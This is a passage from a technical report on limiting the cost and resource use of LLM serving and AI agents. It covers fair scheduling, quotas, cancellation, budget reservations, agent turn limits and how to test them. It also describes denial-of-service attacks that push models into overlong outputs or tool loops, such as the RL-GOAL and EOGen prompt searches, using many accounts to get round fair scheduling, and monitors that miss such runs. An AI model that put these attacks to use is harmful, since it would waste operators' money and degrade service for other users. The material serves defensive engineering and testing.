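The limit grows with the size of the cache, not with time. The test server's cache had room for 10,000 tokens, so the difference could be up to 40,000 units. The 56 GiB cache above has room for 458,752 tokens, so one customer could get ahead by about 917,000 output tokens. At 5,000 tokens a second, that is three minutes of the whole server's work.

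Sheng and colleagues tested the scheduler on requests based on a real chatbot service, with 27 customers. When the server took requests in order of arrival, a few heavy users made everyone wait. With the fair scheduler, only customers who sent more than their share waited much longer. Throughput was 779 tokens a second, compared with 777 when requests were taken in order of arrival. A limit of five requests per customer per minute also protected light users, but throughput fell to 340 because the server rejected requests while it had spare capacity.

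Fair scheduling has some weaknesses as a defence against attacks. This version never interrupts a running request, so a customer who has already filled the memory keeps it until those requests finish. It also treats each account as a separate customer. An attacker sharing a busy server with nine ordinary customers can therefore increase their share of the service from a tenth to half by using nine accounts instead of one.

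Token totals also understate the load from long outputs. By Sheng and colleagues' weights, one request with a 500-token prompt and a 16,000-token answer counts for about two-thirds as much as 32 requests with 500-token prompts and answers. By the memory measure in *Justitia*, it counts for 11 times as much as all 32 together. *Equinox* (2025) also argues that token counts are not enough, and keeps separate totals for the service that users receive and the resources they use.

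Other schedulers try to predict how long each output will be. *DriftSched* (2026) compares several and finds that running the shortest jobs first gives the lowest delays. But it warns that errors in the estimates can accumulate, causing unbalanced queues and very long waits for some requests. Such a scheduler could misjudge a short prompt that causes a very long answer.

### Limits for each tenant

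A tenant is a customer or application that shares the server with others. Operators can combine fair scheduling with several other controls.

| Control | What it protects | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fair scheduling | Each tenant's turn when space becomes free | Running requests keep their memory |
| Concurrency limit | Places in the batch | A few very long requests can fill the cache |
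| Memory quota | Space in the cache | An attacker can use several accounts |
| Skipping ahead in the queue | Small requests behind a large one | Large requests may wait much longer |
| Timeout | Whatever one request holds, after a set time | Many requests can fill the cache sooner |

How much memory a tenant can use under a concurrency limit depends on the length limit. With four requests per tenant and at most 16,384 tokens in each, one tenant can use 8 GiB, or a seventh of the example cache. If each request can reach 131,072 tokens, the same four could need 64 GiB, more than the whole cache. A memory quota avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues recommend setting it for each real customer, because limits per account only slow an attacker who has many accounts.

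Operators can also split some Nvidia accelerators into parts, each with its own processors and memory. According to *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025), the parts still share the connection to the rest of the machine, so one tenant can slow another by moving a lot of data over it. Copying evicted caches to main memory uses the same connection.

Timeouts can harm ordinary users when the server is busy. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, well within a 60-second timeout. If an attack slows the server to 10 tokens a second, the same answer needs 100 seconds and the timeout cuts it off. The user gets nothing useful and will probably try again, which adds to the load.

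### When the client disconnects

A timeout in the customer's program may only close the connection. If the server doesn't detect that, the model keeps generating an answer that nobody will read. If an answer takes 100 seconds and the program times out and resends the request every 20 seconds, the server will soon be running five copies at once.

vLLM had this problem in 2024. njhill (2024), a member of the project, reported that streamed chats, which arrive piece by piece, continued after the client had left. When a request contained several prompts, the server stopped only one of the resulting outputs. It also processed the prompts of cancelled requests that were still in the queue. njhill warned that the effect would compound when an overloaded server made clients time out. vLLM's code now includes a way to cancel both streamed and ordinary requests when the client disconnects.

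OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosted services, says that closing a streamed connection immediately stops both processing and billing at some of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It lists Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock among those where this doesn't work. If the request isn't streamed, the model finishes the answer and the customer pays for all of it, whichever the provider.

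On large systems, the program that receives requests is often separate from the ones that run the model. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes how its Dynamo software passes a cancellation signal to the programs running the model, which still have to check for it and stop. Dynamo's count of cancellations in those programs includes every signal that arrives, even if the model keeps running, so an operator also has to check that the work has stopped and the memory is free.

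## How should each limit be set and enforced?

Cancelling a request saves money only if something decides early enough that the work should stop. A limit makes that decision in advance. If it is too high, a runaway task can spend a month's budget before reaching it. If it is too low, it stops work that customers want. An operator can find a reasonable value in five steps:

1. Measure how much of each quantity normal tasks use.
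2. Set a first limit at a high percentile plus a margin.
3. Work out the most that all the limits together would allow.
4. Compare that with the available capacity and budget.
5. Tighten the limits until the worst case fits.

### Measuring normal use

The 99th percentile is the value that 99 out of 100 tasks don't exceed. It is a better starting point for a limit than the average, which many ordinary tasks exceed, or the largest value in the log, which may come from a runaway task. A margin above it leaves room for unusual but useful tasks.

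Old limits can distort the measurements. If a service has always capped its output at 1,000 tokens, its log contains no answers longer than that, even if many customers needed them. When many replies are exactly 1,000 tokens long, the operator should read some of them. If they are unfinished answers rather than loops, the cap was too low, and the operator needs to raise it temporarily before measuring.

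Easy and hard tasks need separate measurements. If quick questions take three turns and research tasks take forty, no single turn limit suits both.

The margin also matters because a task has to stay within every limit. If five limits each independently stopped 1% of tasks, about 4.9% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁵) would hit at least one.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An online marketplace gives its 500 sellers an assistant for writing product listings. An agent looks up the product over several turns, with one tool call per turn, and writes one or more drafts on the last turn. An image model then makes pictures. The text model is a service that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the image model runs on the marketplace's own accelerator.

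| Quantity | Typical | 99th percentile | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 6 | 24 | 36 |
| Output tokens per generation | 400 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Tokens per tool result | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Drafts | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Pictures | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each limit is about one and a half times the 99th percentile. The instructions and the seller's request take 2,000 tokens, so a typical task uses 33,000 input tokens and 2,400 output tokens and costs 9 cents.

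At the limits, each turn adds up to 10,000 tokens to the history, 4,000 from the model and 6,000 from the tool. The formula for agent loops then gives:

input tokens = 36 × 2,000 + 10,000 × (36 × 35)/2 = 6,372,000

output tokens = (35 + 6) × 4,000 = 164,000

That task costs $14.38, about 160 times as much as the typical one. Each seller may create 20 listings a day, so 500 sellers could cost the marketplace $143,840 in a day, but it can afford to lose only $2,000.

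Some limits save much more than others. Cutting the drafts from six to one saves 20 cents per task, while cutting the turns from 36 to 30 saves $4.16, because the model rereads the history on every turn. Even with a limit of 24 turns, a task could cost $6.78, and that limit would stop about 1% of normal tasks.

An aggregate budget works better here because normal tasks rarely reach several limits at once. Suppose the 99th percentile of total cost is $1.20 per task and $2.60 per seller per day. With a similar margin, the budgets are $1.80 and $4.

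| Limits in force | Most that one task can cost | Most that 500 sellers can cost in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limits and 20 tasks a day | $14.38 | $143,840 |
| Also $1.80 per task | $1.80 | $18,000 |
| Also $4 per seller per day | $1.80 | $2,000 |

The last row fits the budget, but this assumes 500 sellers. If anyone can open an account, the marketplace also needs a limit on the total.

The marketplace wants nobody to wait more than a minute for pictures, and its accelerator runs 15 sampling steps a second. If ten sellers each request three pictures at the current maximum of 50 steps, that makes 1,500 steps, and the last seller waits 100 seconds. Lowering the maximum to 30 steps, the point at which this model's pictures stop improving, cuts that wait to 60 seconds.

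The individual limits are still useful with budgets in place because they determine how much one call can spend before the next check. On the last turn of the worst task, the model could read 352,000 tokens and write six drafts of 4,000 tokens each, which would cost 94 cents. The marketplace should measure normal use again whenever it changes models.

### Where each check belongs

A check can only prevent work that hasn't started, so each check should run as soon as the information it needs is available.

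| Place | What to check | Before the software… |
|---|---|---|
| Request validation | Candidates, prompts, steps, picture size, output cap and their product | copies the request or opens a file |
| Inference engine | Running outputs and free space in the KV cache | starts an output |
| Agent loop | Turns, tool calls, the size of tool results and the cost so far | calls a model or tool, or starts another agent |
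| Account | Spending by each user and by everyone together | starts any paid work |

In the case of the huge candidate count, vLLM validated the request too late. It now has similar checks for files and other data. For example, a client can send embeddings (lists of numbers that a model uses in place of text or pictures) in a compact format that leaves out the zeros. According to vLLM, a few hundred bytes in this format can expand into hundreds of gigabytes. The data includes its expanded size, so the server can compare that with a maximum, 2 GiB by default, before allocating memory.

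A file's description of its contents may be false. vLLM limits audio to ten minutes, and software calculates the length by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate recorded in the file. If that rate is falsely given as one million samples per second, 600 million samples appear to last ten minutes but take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each. vLLM therefore also limits the memory that decoding may use to 256 MiB.

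Sometimes the size isn't known in advance. When vLLM downloads a picture or recording from a web address, it counts the data as it arrives and stops the download at 256 MB. For all of these settings, 0 means "no limit", so an operator who enters 0 to forbid such files would remove the protection instead.

An operator who puts all the limits in a proxy has to block every other route to the server, or callers can bypass the limits. vLLM, for example, has an optional second interface for programs on the same private network. It requires no password, and anyone who can reach it can send as many generation requests as they like.

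The agent loop and the account each need their own check. The loop can check each step before it starts, but it may not have spending figures for other agents on the same account. The account's figures cover all the agents but usually arrive late. A cloud server that an agent has rented may not appear in either place, so the cloud account needs a separate limit.

### Reserving money before spending it

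A program can check a budget before every call and still exceed it. Suppose $1.00 is left and three calls arrive together, each of which could cost up to 60 cents. If the program checks each call against the full $1.00, all three pass. Each then costs 40 cents, for a total of $1.20.

| Event | Check only | Check and reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Call A arrives | Balance is $1.00, so A starts | Balance is $1.00, so A reserves $0.60 and starts |
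| Call B arrives | Balance is still $1.00, so B starts | Balance is $0.40, so B waits |
| Call C arrives | Balance is still $1.00, so C starts | Balance is $0.40, so C waits |
| First calls finish | All three have cost $1.20 | A gives back $0.20, so B reserves $0.60 and starts |
| B finishes | | B gives back $0.20, and C can't start |

In the middle column, each check correctly found money left in the budget because no call had been charged yet. If a system starts calls whenever any money is left, k parallel calls with a maximum cost of r each can overrun the budget by almost k × r. For fifty calls with a maximum cost of 60 cents each, that is nearly $30.

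Reserving the maximum prevents this. Hotels do the same when they block a sum on a guest's card and later charge only for what the guest used. For a model call, the reservation is:

input tokens × input price + candidates × output cap × output price

The check and the reservation have to be a single indivisible operation, which most databases support. Otherwise two calls can read the same balance before either changes it.

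An output cap far above normal use makes reservations block legitimate work. On the second turn of a typical task in the marketplace example, the model reads 3,400 tokens and may write up to 4,000, so the program reserves 4.7 cents. The model writes only 400 tokens and the call costs 1.1 cents, so the program releases the other 3.6 cents. With an output cap of 32,000 tokens, the program would have to reserve 33 cents per call. A $4 budget would then allow only twelve such calls at once, although together they would normally cost about 13 cents.

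If the connection breaks during a call, the program should keep the money for that call reserved until it knows what the call cost, because the model may still be generating. After a crash, the program has to compare old reservations with the provider's records, or the money stays reserved.

Many products only check usage against the limit. Azure API Management, a gateway program that passes requests from applications to models, can estimate the size of a prompt in advance, but it can't count the tokens in the reply until it arrives. Microsoft warns that simultaneous requests can therefore exceed the limit, after which the gateway blocks further requests until the limit resets. An operator can keep the overrun small by limiting how many requests each caller may run at once.

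The Azure limit can also let through more tokens than the operator expects. Each regional gateway keeps its own count, so a limit of 5,000 tokens a minute in three regions allows up to 15,000 in total. Quotas for longer periods reset at the start of each calendar period, so a caller can use one full daily quota just before midnight UTC and another just after.

### Child agents and restarts

Reservations don't help if every new agent gets a new budget. Three generations of subagents can produce 156 agents, which could spend $280.80 if each had its own $1.80. If they all draw on the first agent's budget, the total limit stays at $1.80.

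A limit on depth doesn't restrict how many workflows a single parent can start. *Infinite recursion protection*, from the manual for Bubble, a tool for building web applications, describes a maximum on how many times in a row workflows may schedule one another. This stops an endless chain, but it doesn't stop one workflow from starting 1,000 others, because they are all only one level deep.

Child agents can share one budget or each receive a fixed portion of it. If they share, one runaway agent can use up the budget before the others finish. Fixed portions prevent this, but one agent may run out while another has plenty left, so agents should return what they don't use. Fixed portions are also safer when agents read untrusted content, because anything one agent reads can waste only that agent's portion.

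When an operator sets a maximum cost for an unattended run of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spending by subagents counts towards it. According to Anthropic, once the run reaches the maximum, it can't start more subagents, and Claude Code stops those still working in the background. But Claude Code relies on its own estimate of the cost, which can differ from the bill, and spending can go past the maximum.

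The total also resets when somebody resumes the conversation. A script that automatically resumes a stopped run ten times, with a $5 limit each time, can spend over $50. The Codex sessions that restarted hundreds of times show that this risk is realistic. The budget therefore has to apply to the whole task, with the total stored outside the session.

Organisations can nest budgets in the same way. In ChatGPT's business plans, OpenAI applies each user's limit and the workspace's spending cap independently, so raising one user's limit doesn't raise the workspace's cap.

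### What current software enforces

Agent frameworks, the libraries that run the loop, usually limit the number of turns. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the OpenAI Agents SDK stops a run with an error when it exceeds its maximum number of turns. The default is 10, according to Tessl, a third-party registry of software packages. A developer can turn the limit off.

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, limits the number of supersteps in a run. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives a default of 25. Each model call is one superstep, and so is each round of tool calls, however many tools run in it. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's forum, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. The run probably used about 34 supersteps: one to start, 17 for the model calls and 16 for the rounds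 of tool calls between them.

A reply to nirgi gives the number of model calls, N, that fit within a limit of L:

N ≤ (L − once-per-run hooks) / (2 + once-per-call hooks)

Hooks are code that a developer attaches to run before or after the agent or the model. Without hooks, the default limit of 25 supersteps allows 12 model calls. With one hook per model call, it allows eight, so adding a harmless logging function could stop tasks that used to finish. The reply recommends setting separate limits on model calls and tool calls based on what the product needs, and setting the superstep limit to five to ten times the most the run should need.

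A superstep limit can be too tight for the model and too loose for the tools at the same time. A round with a hundred paid searches may still count as one superstep. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes another problem, a component that ignores limits below 25. If an operator enters 10, the component uses the next available setting or the default instead.

Some agent frameworks count tokens. Strands Agents, for example, can limit the total input and output tokens of a run, including the history that the model rereads. This limit tracks cost much more closely than a limit on turns, but it is documented as a soft cap, so an operator should allow for runs that exceed it.

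Gateways apply limits across many applications. Google Cloud's *LLMTokenQuota policy* describes a quota for its Apigee gateway that counts tokens and enforces limits through separate functions. Counting alone doesn't limit usage, so an operator also has to make sure that enforcement is on.

At the account level, providers offer both alerts and limits. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that an alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while a hard limit rejects further requests. The hard limit takes effect with a delay, so spending can go slightly over. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that monthly project caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for anything they use in that time.

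| Software or service | What it limits | Default or maximum | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Candidates per prompt | 16,384 by default | Hard, before work starts |
| vLLM text completions | Output tokens per candidate | 16 unless the caller sets a cap | Hard |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns per run | 10 by default | Hard |
| LangGraph | Supersteps per run | 25 by default | Hard |
| Claude Code, unattended | Turns per run | No limit by default | Hard if set |
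| Claude Code, unattended | Estimated cost per run | Operator chooses | Stops the run, but can overrun |
| Strands Agents | Total tokens per run | Developer chooses | Soft |
| Azure API Management | Tokens per minute or longer period | Operator chooses | Hard, but parallel requests can overrun |
| OpenAI spend alert | Spending | Customer chooses | Alert only |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Monthly spending | Customer chooses | Hard, with a slight overrun |
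| Gemini API project cap | Monthly spending | Customer chooses | Hard, about ten minutes late |

A ten-minute delay matters more when money is being spent faster. A user's *Feature Request* on Google's forum argues that an accidental loop could cost thousands of dollars in that time. At $10 per million output tokens, spending $1,000 in ten minutes requires about 167,000 tokens a second, a rate that many parallel calls can reach but a single loop can't.

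Providers also set caps. Google limits Gemini API accounts to $250 in the first paid tier, $2,000 in the second and between $20,000 and over $100,000 in the third. Accounts move up as they spend more and get older. OpenAI also moves organisations to higher tiers automatically as their spending grows. A company that relies on the provider's cap could therefore see that cap rise tenfold without anyone there choosing a new figure.

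### When an account limit behaves unexpectedly

OpenAI hasn't always offered a hard limit on projects. In *Project limits not being respected*, a forum user reports that support staff confirmed the limits had become notifications only, although the documentation still described them as hard. This makes it more plausible that the $600 limit in the image-analysis case was only an alert. OpenAI's current documentation describes both hard limits and alerts, so operators need to check which they have.

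Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that each spend cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. An agent with access to five projects could therefore spend up to the cap in each one. Google Cloud also counts costs before discounts and credits, so a customer with $400 in credits would reach a $1,000 cap after paying $600.

A cap can also block a customer too early. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) reports that Google rejected requests for over 15 hours while the spending page showed only ¥9,089. The post doesn't establish the cause. If a service can't tolerate such an interruption, its owner needs a way to reach the provider quickly or a second provider to switch to.

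An operator should use the provider's cap as a last resort and set a lower limit in its own software. In the marketplace example, the program limits sellers to a combined total of $2,000 a day. A monthly provider cap of $60,000 couldn't replace this limit, because a fault could use up the whole month's money on the first day.

### What should happen at a limit

Software can reject the work, cut it short, return what it has finished or ask a person whether to continue.

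| Response | Where it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Requests that are too large from the start | Wastes everything if the work is under way |
| Truncate | Text that is useful without its ending | The answer may be missing or unusable |
| Return partial work | Research, searches and other work in stages | Needs money for a final call |
| Ask a person | Long or valuable tasks | Somebody has to be available |

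Rejecting a request before work starts uses almost no resources. The error message can name the setting to lower, and it should make clear whether to try again. Azure's gateway returns error 429 when a caller exceeds the per-minute limit and 403 when the quota for a longer period runs out, so a program can wait in the first case and stop in the second. OpenAI returns 429 even when the caller has reached a monthly spending limit and gives the reason in a separate code, so a program that retries every 429 may keep trying until the end of the month.

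Truncation suits a story or a list, but not computer code or a structured record, which may be useless without its last line.

An abrupt error in an agent loop can waste all the work done so far. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of the OpenAI Agents SDK reports that the agent had apparently completed some of the task, but the user could retrieve neither the final output nor the last tool result. Catching the error and trying another round produced the same error. The SDK lets a developer supply a handler that returns a prepared message instead. This prevents a crash, but a standard apology doesn't include any of the finished work.

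LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a LangGraph agent can track its remaining steps and return what it has before they run out. A developer can also save the agent's state after every step, so that even after an error someone can raise the limit and continue from the same point.

A money budget needs a similar reserve. Suppose the agent in the marketplace example has a history of 200,000 tokens. Rereading it costs 40 cents, and writing a 4,000-token summary costs 4 cents. To stay within its $1.80 budget, the agent has to stop researching once it has spent $1.36, which leaves 44 cents for the summary.

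OWASP recommends graceful degradation, in which a service under heavy load keeps some of its functions instead of failing completely. For example, when a seller has used most of their daily budget, the marketplace could offer one draft instead of six. The seller still gets a listing, and the marketplace should explain why there is only one draft.

Asking a person for approval works best if the agent can stop completely while it waits, saving its state and releasing its accelerator memory and any rented servers. The request should include the work done so far, the amount spent and the extra amount requested. A "continue" button alone gives the person no basis for a decision, and an automatic top-up raises the limit without asking anyone.

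### Why tight limits can be a mistake

Useful agent tasks can now run for hours and take hundreds of turns. A default limit of ten turns would stop such a task near its beginning. Stopping it near the end is worse, because the customer has already paid for nearly all the work and may have to pay for it again. Zhang and colleagues tested a 10-cent limit that stopped several tasks near the end.

Operators can estimate the cost of a limit that is too strict. If the marketplace's sellers create 2,500 listings a day and the $1.80 budget stops 0.4% of them, ten tasks fail each day and waste up to $18. That loss is worth accepting to reduce the worst-case cost by $12.58 per task, but it would not be if the ten tasks were urgent reports for important customers.

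A tight limit can push developers towards designs that are harder to control. Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced that the company's service for long-running programs now allows 10,000 steps by default and 25,000 at most, up from a previous limit of 1,024. Cloudflare notes that developers no longer need to divide long jobs into child workflows. When a job is divided that way, each child may have its own limit and nobody may be adding up the total.

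Cloudflare left its limit on stored data unchanged, at 1 GB for paying customers. An operator can similarly allow an agent many more turns while leaving its dollar budget unchanged. Two hundred turns of status checks may cost less than ten turns with large documents, so a loose turn limit and a strict budget often suit long tasks better than the reverse.

Limits can also vary by task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*, from the documentation of a program that manages coding agents, describes a turn limit that the program calculates from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. A caller who knows the task can set an exact number instead. This is practical inside a company, but a caller on a public service might be an attacker, and an agent that can set limits for its child agents could undo those limits. A variable limit therefore needs a fixed maximum that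 neither the caller nor the agent can change.

For tasks above the usual limit, the operator can require higher levels of approval as the cost rises. The marketplace might let an agent spend up to $1.80 without asking, up to $10 with the seller's approval and up to $50 with a manager's. All of this spending has to come out of the same total. To allow five $50 jobs a day, the marketplace would have to add $250 to that total or reduce each seller's daily budget from $4 to $3.50.

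## How are limits and monitors tested?

An operator who sets a budget of $1.80 per task still has to test whether the software stops at $1.80. It may check the limit too late, count the wrong thing or leave one route into the server unchecked. Many of these faults show up in tests that don't need a real model, and such tests are cheap enough to run after every code change.

### One limit at a time

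A boundary test tries values at and around a limit. Suppose a server allows 64 outputs per request.

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| n = 64 | 64 outputs |
| n = 65 | Rejection |
| n missing | One output, the default |
| n = 0 | Rejection |
| 65 prompts with n = 1 | Rejection |

The tests in the first two rows catch a limit that is off by one. A missing value needs its own test because the software may fill in the default only after the check. Zero should be tested in both requests and the operator's settings, since some vLLM settings treat it as "no limit". The last row tests whether the same load can get through a different field, as it could in vLLM when a flaw let callers send prompt lists of any length.

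OSV's record of that flaw proposes four tests: a single prompt, a list within the limit, an oversized list of texts, and an oversized list of prompts already converted to token numbers. The last test is easy to get wrong because a plain list of 3,000 token numbers is one long prompt, while a list of 3,000 short lists is 3,000 prompts. A fifth test should check that the server still accepts the long single prompt.

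The record also requires the server to reject the oversized lists before it creates any generator, the object that collects one prompt's output from the engine. To check this, a tester can replace the engine with a stub, a simple stand-in that counts the server's calls, and confirm that the count is zero. An error message alone is weak evidence of protection, because a server that prepares 100,000 prompts before returning the error has already done much of the harmful work.

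### Every field just under its cap

Combination tests check the limit on a request's total output. If the budget is 100,000 output tokens, the server should accept a request with five prompts, five candidates per prompt and 4,000 tokens per candidate, which totals exactly 100,000. It should reject the same request at 4,001 tokens per candidate, even though each field is within its own cap.

Missing values can also break the multiplication. If the caller sets no output cap and the program treats the missing cap as zero, the product is zero and any request passes. Very large values can do the same in languages that store whole numbers in 32 bits. For example, 1,024 prompts × 1,024 candidates × 4,096 tokens is 2³², which such a program would store as zero.

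Six fields, each with an ordinary, a maximum and a missing value, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A computer can run them all quickly against a stub engine.

### Agents that never finish

To test an agent's turn limit, a developer can replace one of its tools with a stub that always fails or always reports that a job is pending. With a limit of 36 turns, the agent should stop by the 36th and return its partial work. But a real model may stop after five turns, in which case the test passes without reaching the limit. The developer can avoid this by also replacing the model with a program that always requests another tool call.

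*RADAgent* (2026) describes a test of the limits on an agent that analyses DNA sequencing data. When the agent repeats a tool call, its software sends the model a reminder to stop and summarise. The researchers tested this with two artificial models. One stopped at the fourth turn if it received a reminder and otherwise ran to the cap on calls. The other ignored all reminders and always ran to the cap. In real sessions, reminders stopped 12 of 14 loops and the cap ended the other two.

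The developer should also restart the session halfway through, and let the agent start child agents, to check that the total carries over.

These tests cover only the loops that the developer thought of. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for endless loops by reading an agent's code without running it. The program traces how a model's output can lead to another model or tool call, and checks whether a limit covers that path. It reported 74 faults in 6,549 public repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

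In one confirmed case, a function that appeared to make a single model call contained its own loop, which ran for as long as the model kept generating web search requests. A turn limit in the surrounding agent would have counted all those model calls as one. The 92% confirmation rate means the program's reports are usually right, but it doesn't measure how many faults the program missed.

### Cancellation and parallel spending

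In a cancellation test, the tester closes the connection partway through a long answer, then counts the tokens the model generates afterwards and checks that the request's KV cache memory is released. Streamed answers, requests with several prompts, and requests still waiting in the queue are worth testing, given the faults vLLM had in 2024.

A test of parallel spending should send many calls to the budget check at once. Suppose $10 is left and each of 50 calls must reserve 60 cents. Only 16 should start, because a 17th would bring the total reserved to $10.20. A stub model should keep those 16 calls open until the program has checked all 50. Otherwise some may finish early and release money for others, and the test may miss a fault in the check. The tester can then repeat the test with a broken connection and with a crash, and check that spending never exceeds $10.

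### Ordinary traffic beside expensive requests

Load tests show how requests that use a lot of compute affect other users. Miao and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on one accelerator for 3,000 seconds, with a new request every two to four seconds. 90% of the requests came from 200 ordinary accounts and the rest from an attacker with 20 accounts.

| Setting | Requests running | KV cache in use | Wait for first token | Tokens per second |
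|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no control | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40 ms | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30 ms | 71.3 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% | 43 ms | 56.0 |
| Stopping suspicious requests early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68 ms | 44.2 |

The rate limit did little because the attacker sent requests no more often than ordinary users did. The last row is surprising. Miao and colleagues say that later attack requests took up the capacity that early stopping had freed. But a simple formula makes this hard to accept:

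average requests running = requests arriving per second × average seconds each one takes

At one request every three seconds, 26 running requests means the average request took 78 seconds, compared with 52 without the control. Stopping some requests early should have lowered that average. The results have no error ranges, so the increase may be due to chance or a fault in the control. An operator should repeat the test several times before relying on it.

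The cache was also mostly empty, so these results don't cover the much longer waits that begin when memory runs out. A tester should keep raising the load until the cache fills, and record the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average. The program that sends requests has to keep to its schedule even when answers are late. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, it slows down with the server, and the queue that real users would cause never forms.

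### Measuring over-generation

A load test needs a supply of expensive requests. BenchOverflow provides ones in plain language. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, published a benchmark in December 2025 that searches for short prompts with very long outputs, without access to the model's internals. Its main measure is the over-generation factor (OGF):

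OGF = output tokens / context window

A run stalls if it reaches the output cap without an end marker. The stall rate is the share of runs that stall.

The benchmark has two automated attackers. EOGen starts with 20 prompts of three to seven word-like tokens, keeps the half that work best, and recombines and alters them over hundreds of rounds. RL-GOAL is a small network that learns by trial and error to write a prefix of up to 64 tokens aimed at a chosen output length. Manu and colleagues trained it on LLaMA-2-7B and tested it on four models, with 1,000 runs each. The cap in this test was 16,384 tokens. The table compares runs with and without the prefix.

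| Model | Average OGF | Average output tokens | Stall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 → 2.04 | 1,477 → 8,342 | 0.2% → 28.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.09 → 0.50 | 369 → 2,055 | 0% → 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 2.70 | 2,687 → 11,061 | 2.3% → 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 → 1.52 | 1,671 → 3,113 | 1.8% → 0.3% |

Manu and colleagues call LLaMA-2-13B-chat comparatively robust, and it never stalled. But its output grew by a factor of 5.6, the same as LLaMA-2-7B's. The OGF doesn't reflect this growth because it compares output with the context window rather than normal output. It also makes newer models look safer than they are, since an output of 16,384 tokens would give an OGF of only about 0.016 for a model with a million-token window.

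Serving programs such as vLLM normally stop generating when the prompt and output fill the context window, so the OGF couldn't exceed 1 there. Manu and colleagues used software that let the models continue past that point.

EOGen's results were mixed. On Phi-3-mini, its prompts had an average OGF of 1.39, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions. On DeepSeek-Coder-7B, they scored 0.49, about the same as short prompts of random words (0.50).

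All the models were small and are now old. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a review of web security published in September 2026, still lists standardised benchmarks for resource exhaustion as future work.

### Converting a score to another cap

A stall rate is hard to interpret unless its cap is also reported. Three of the four models have a context window of 4,096 tokens, so the benchmark's results also include how many of their runs reached one, two and four times that length.

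| Model | Reached 4,096 tokens | Reached 8,192 | Reached 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 88.2% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 35.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 79.4% | 64.3% | 46.0% |

Phi-3-mini had the highest stall rate under the actual cap, but with a cap of 4,096 tokens, LLaMA-2-7B would have had the highest, at about 88%. Four-fifths of the LLaMA-2-7B runs that reached 8,192 tokens went on to reach 16,384, which fits the earlier explanation that loops sustain themselves.

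A result under a high cap can be converted to a lower one because the lower cap only cuts the same outputs short. At a cap of 4,096 tokens, LLaMA-2-7B's average output would be at least 3,613 tokens, counting only the 88.2% of runs that reach the cap, and at most 4,096. Converting to a higher cap is much less certain. If the cap were 32,768, the runs that stalled could stop immediately or continue to the new cap, so the average could be from 8,342 to about 13,044 tokens.

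Each prompt also needs many runs. If a prompt stalls in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include no stalls (0.95¹⁰). It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Comparing a task with normal use

Even a limit that works perfectly allows waste below it, which monitors are meant to find. In the marketplace example, a task that normally costs 9 cents could cost $1.79 without reaching its budget.

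*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking request sizes, tokens and cost per request, time spent converting text into tokens, and gateway errors. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens, and temporarily isolating or slowing users whose requests repeatedly reach the maximum length.

The ratio of output to input may detect overlong answers, but it can miss tool loops. In the *Clawdrain* tests, the attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro raised input much more than output. The ratio fell from 0.020 to 0.006, so the attacked run would have looked less suspicious than the ordinary one.

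Comparing each tool's current use with its past use is more promising. If a weather lookup normally takes one call and 90 output tokens, a run with six calls and 57,000 tokens stands out, even if both numbers would be normal for a research task. The safety models tested in *Beyond Max Tokens* missed almost all such runs.

False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 100,000 tasks a day, ten of them attacks, and its monitor flags the 0.1% of ordinary tasks that use the most resources. Even if the monitor catches all ten attacks, about 100 of its 110 alarms will be false. The service can reasonably respond to such an alarm by lowering the task's remaining budget or asking someone to look at it, but closing an account on that evidence would be hard to justify.

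### Perplexity and repeated text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. A filter that rejects prompts above a chosen value catches many attacks made of near-random tokens, but it misses fluent ones. In Miao and colleagues' load test, such a filter reduced the average number of running requests from 17.4 to 11.0.

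Two monitors in the same study examined finished outputs. One looked for repeated phrases and text that compresses unusually well. It flagged only ten outputs, fewer than 5% of the attacks, because the attacked model kept rephrasing its doubts. The other used a language model to judge whether the reasoning was excessive, and it missed up to 65.6% of attacks. By the time either monitor ran, the attacked model had usually written 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, so the monitor could at most block the account's later requests.

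### Repeated tool calls

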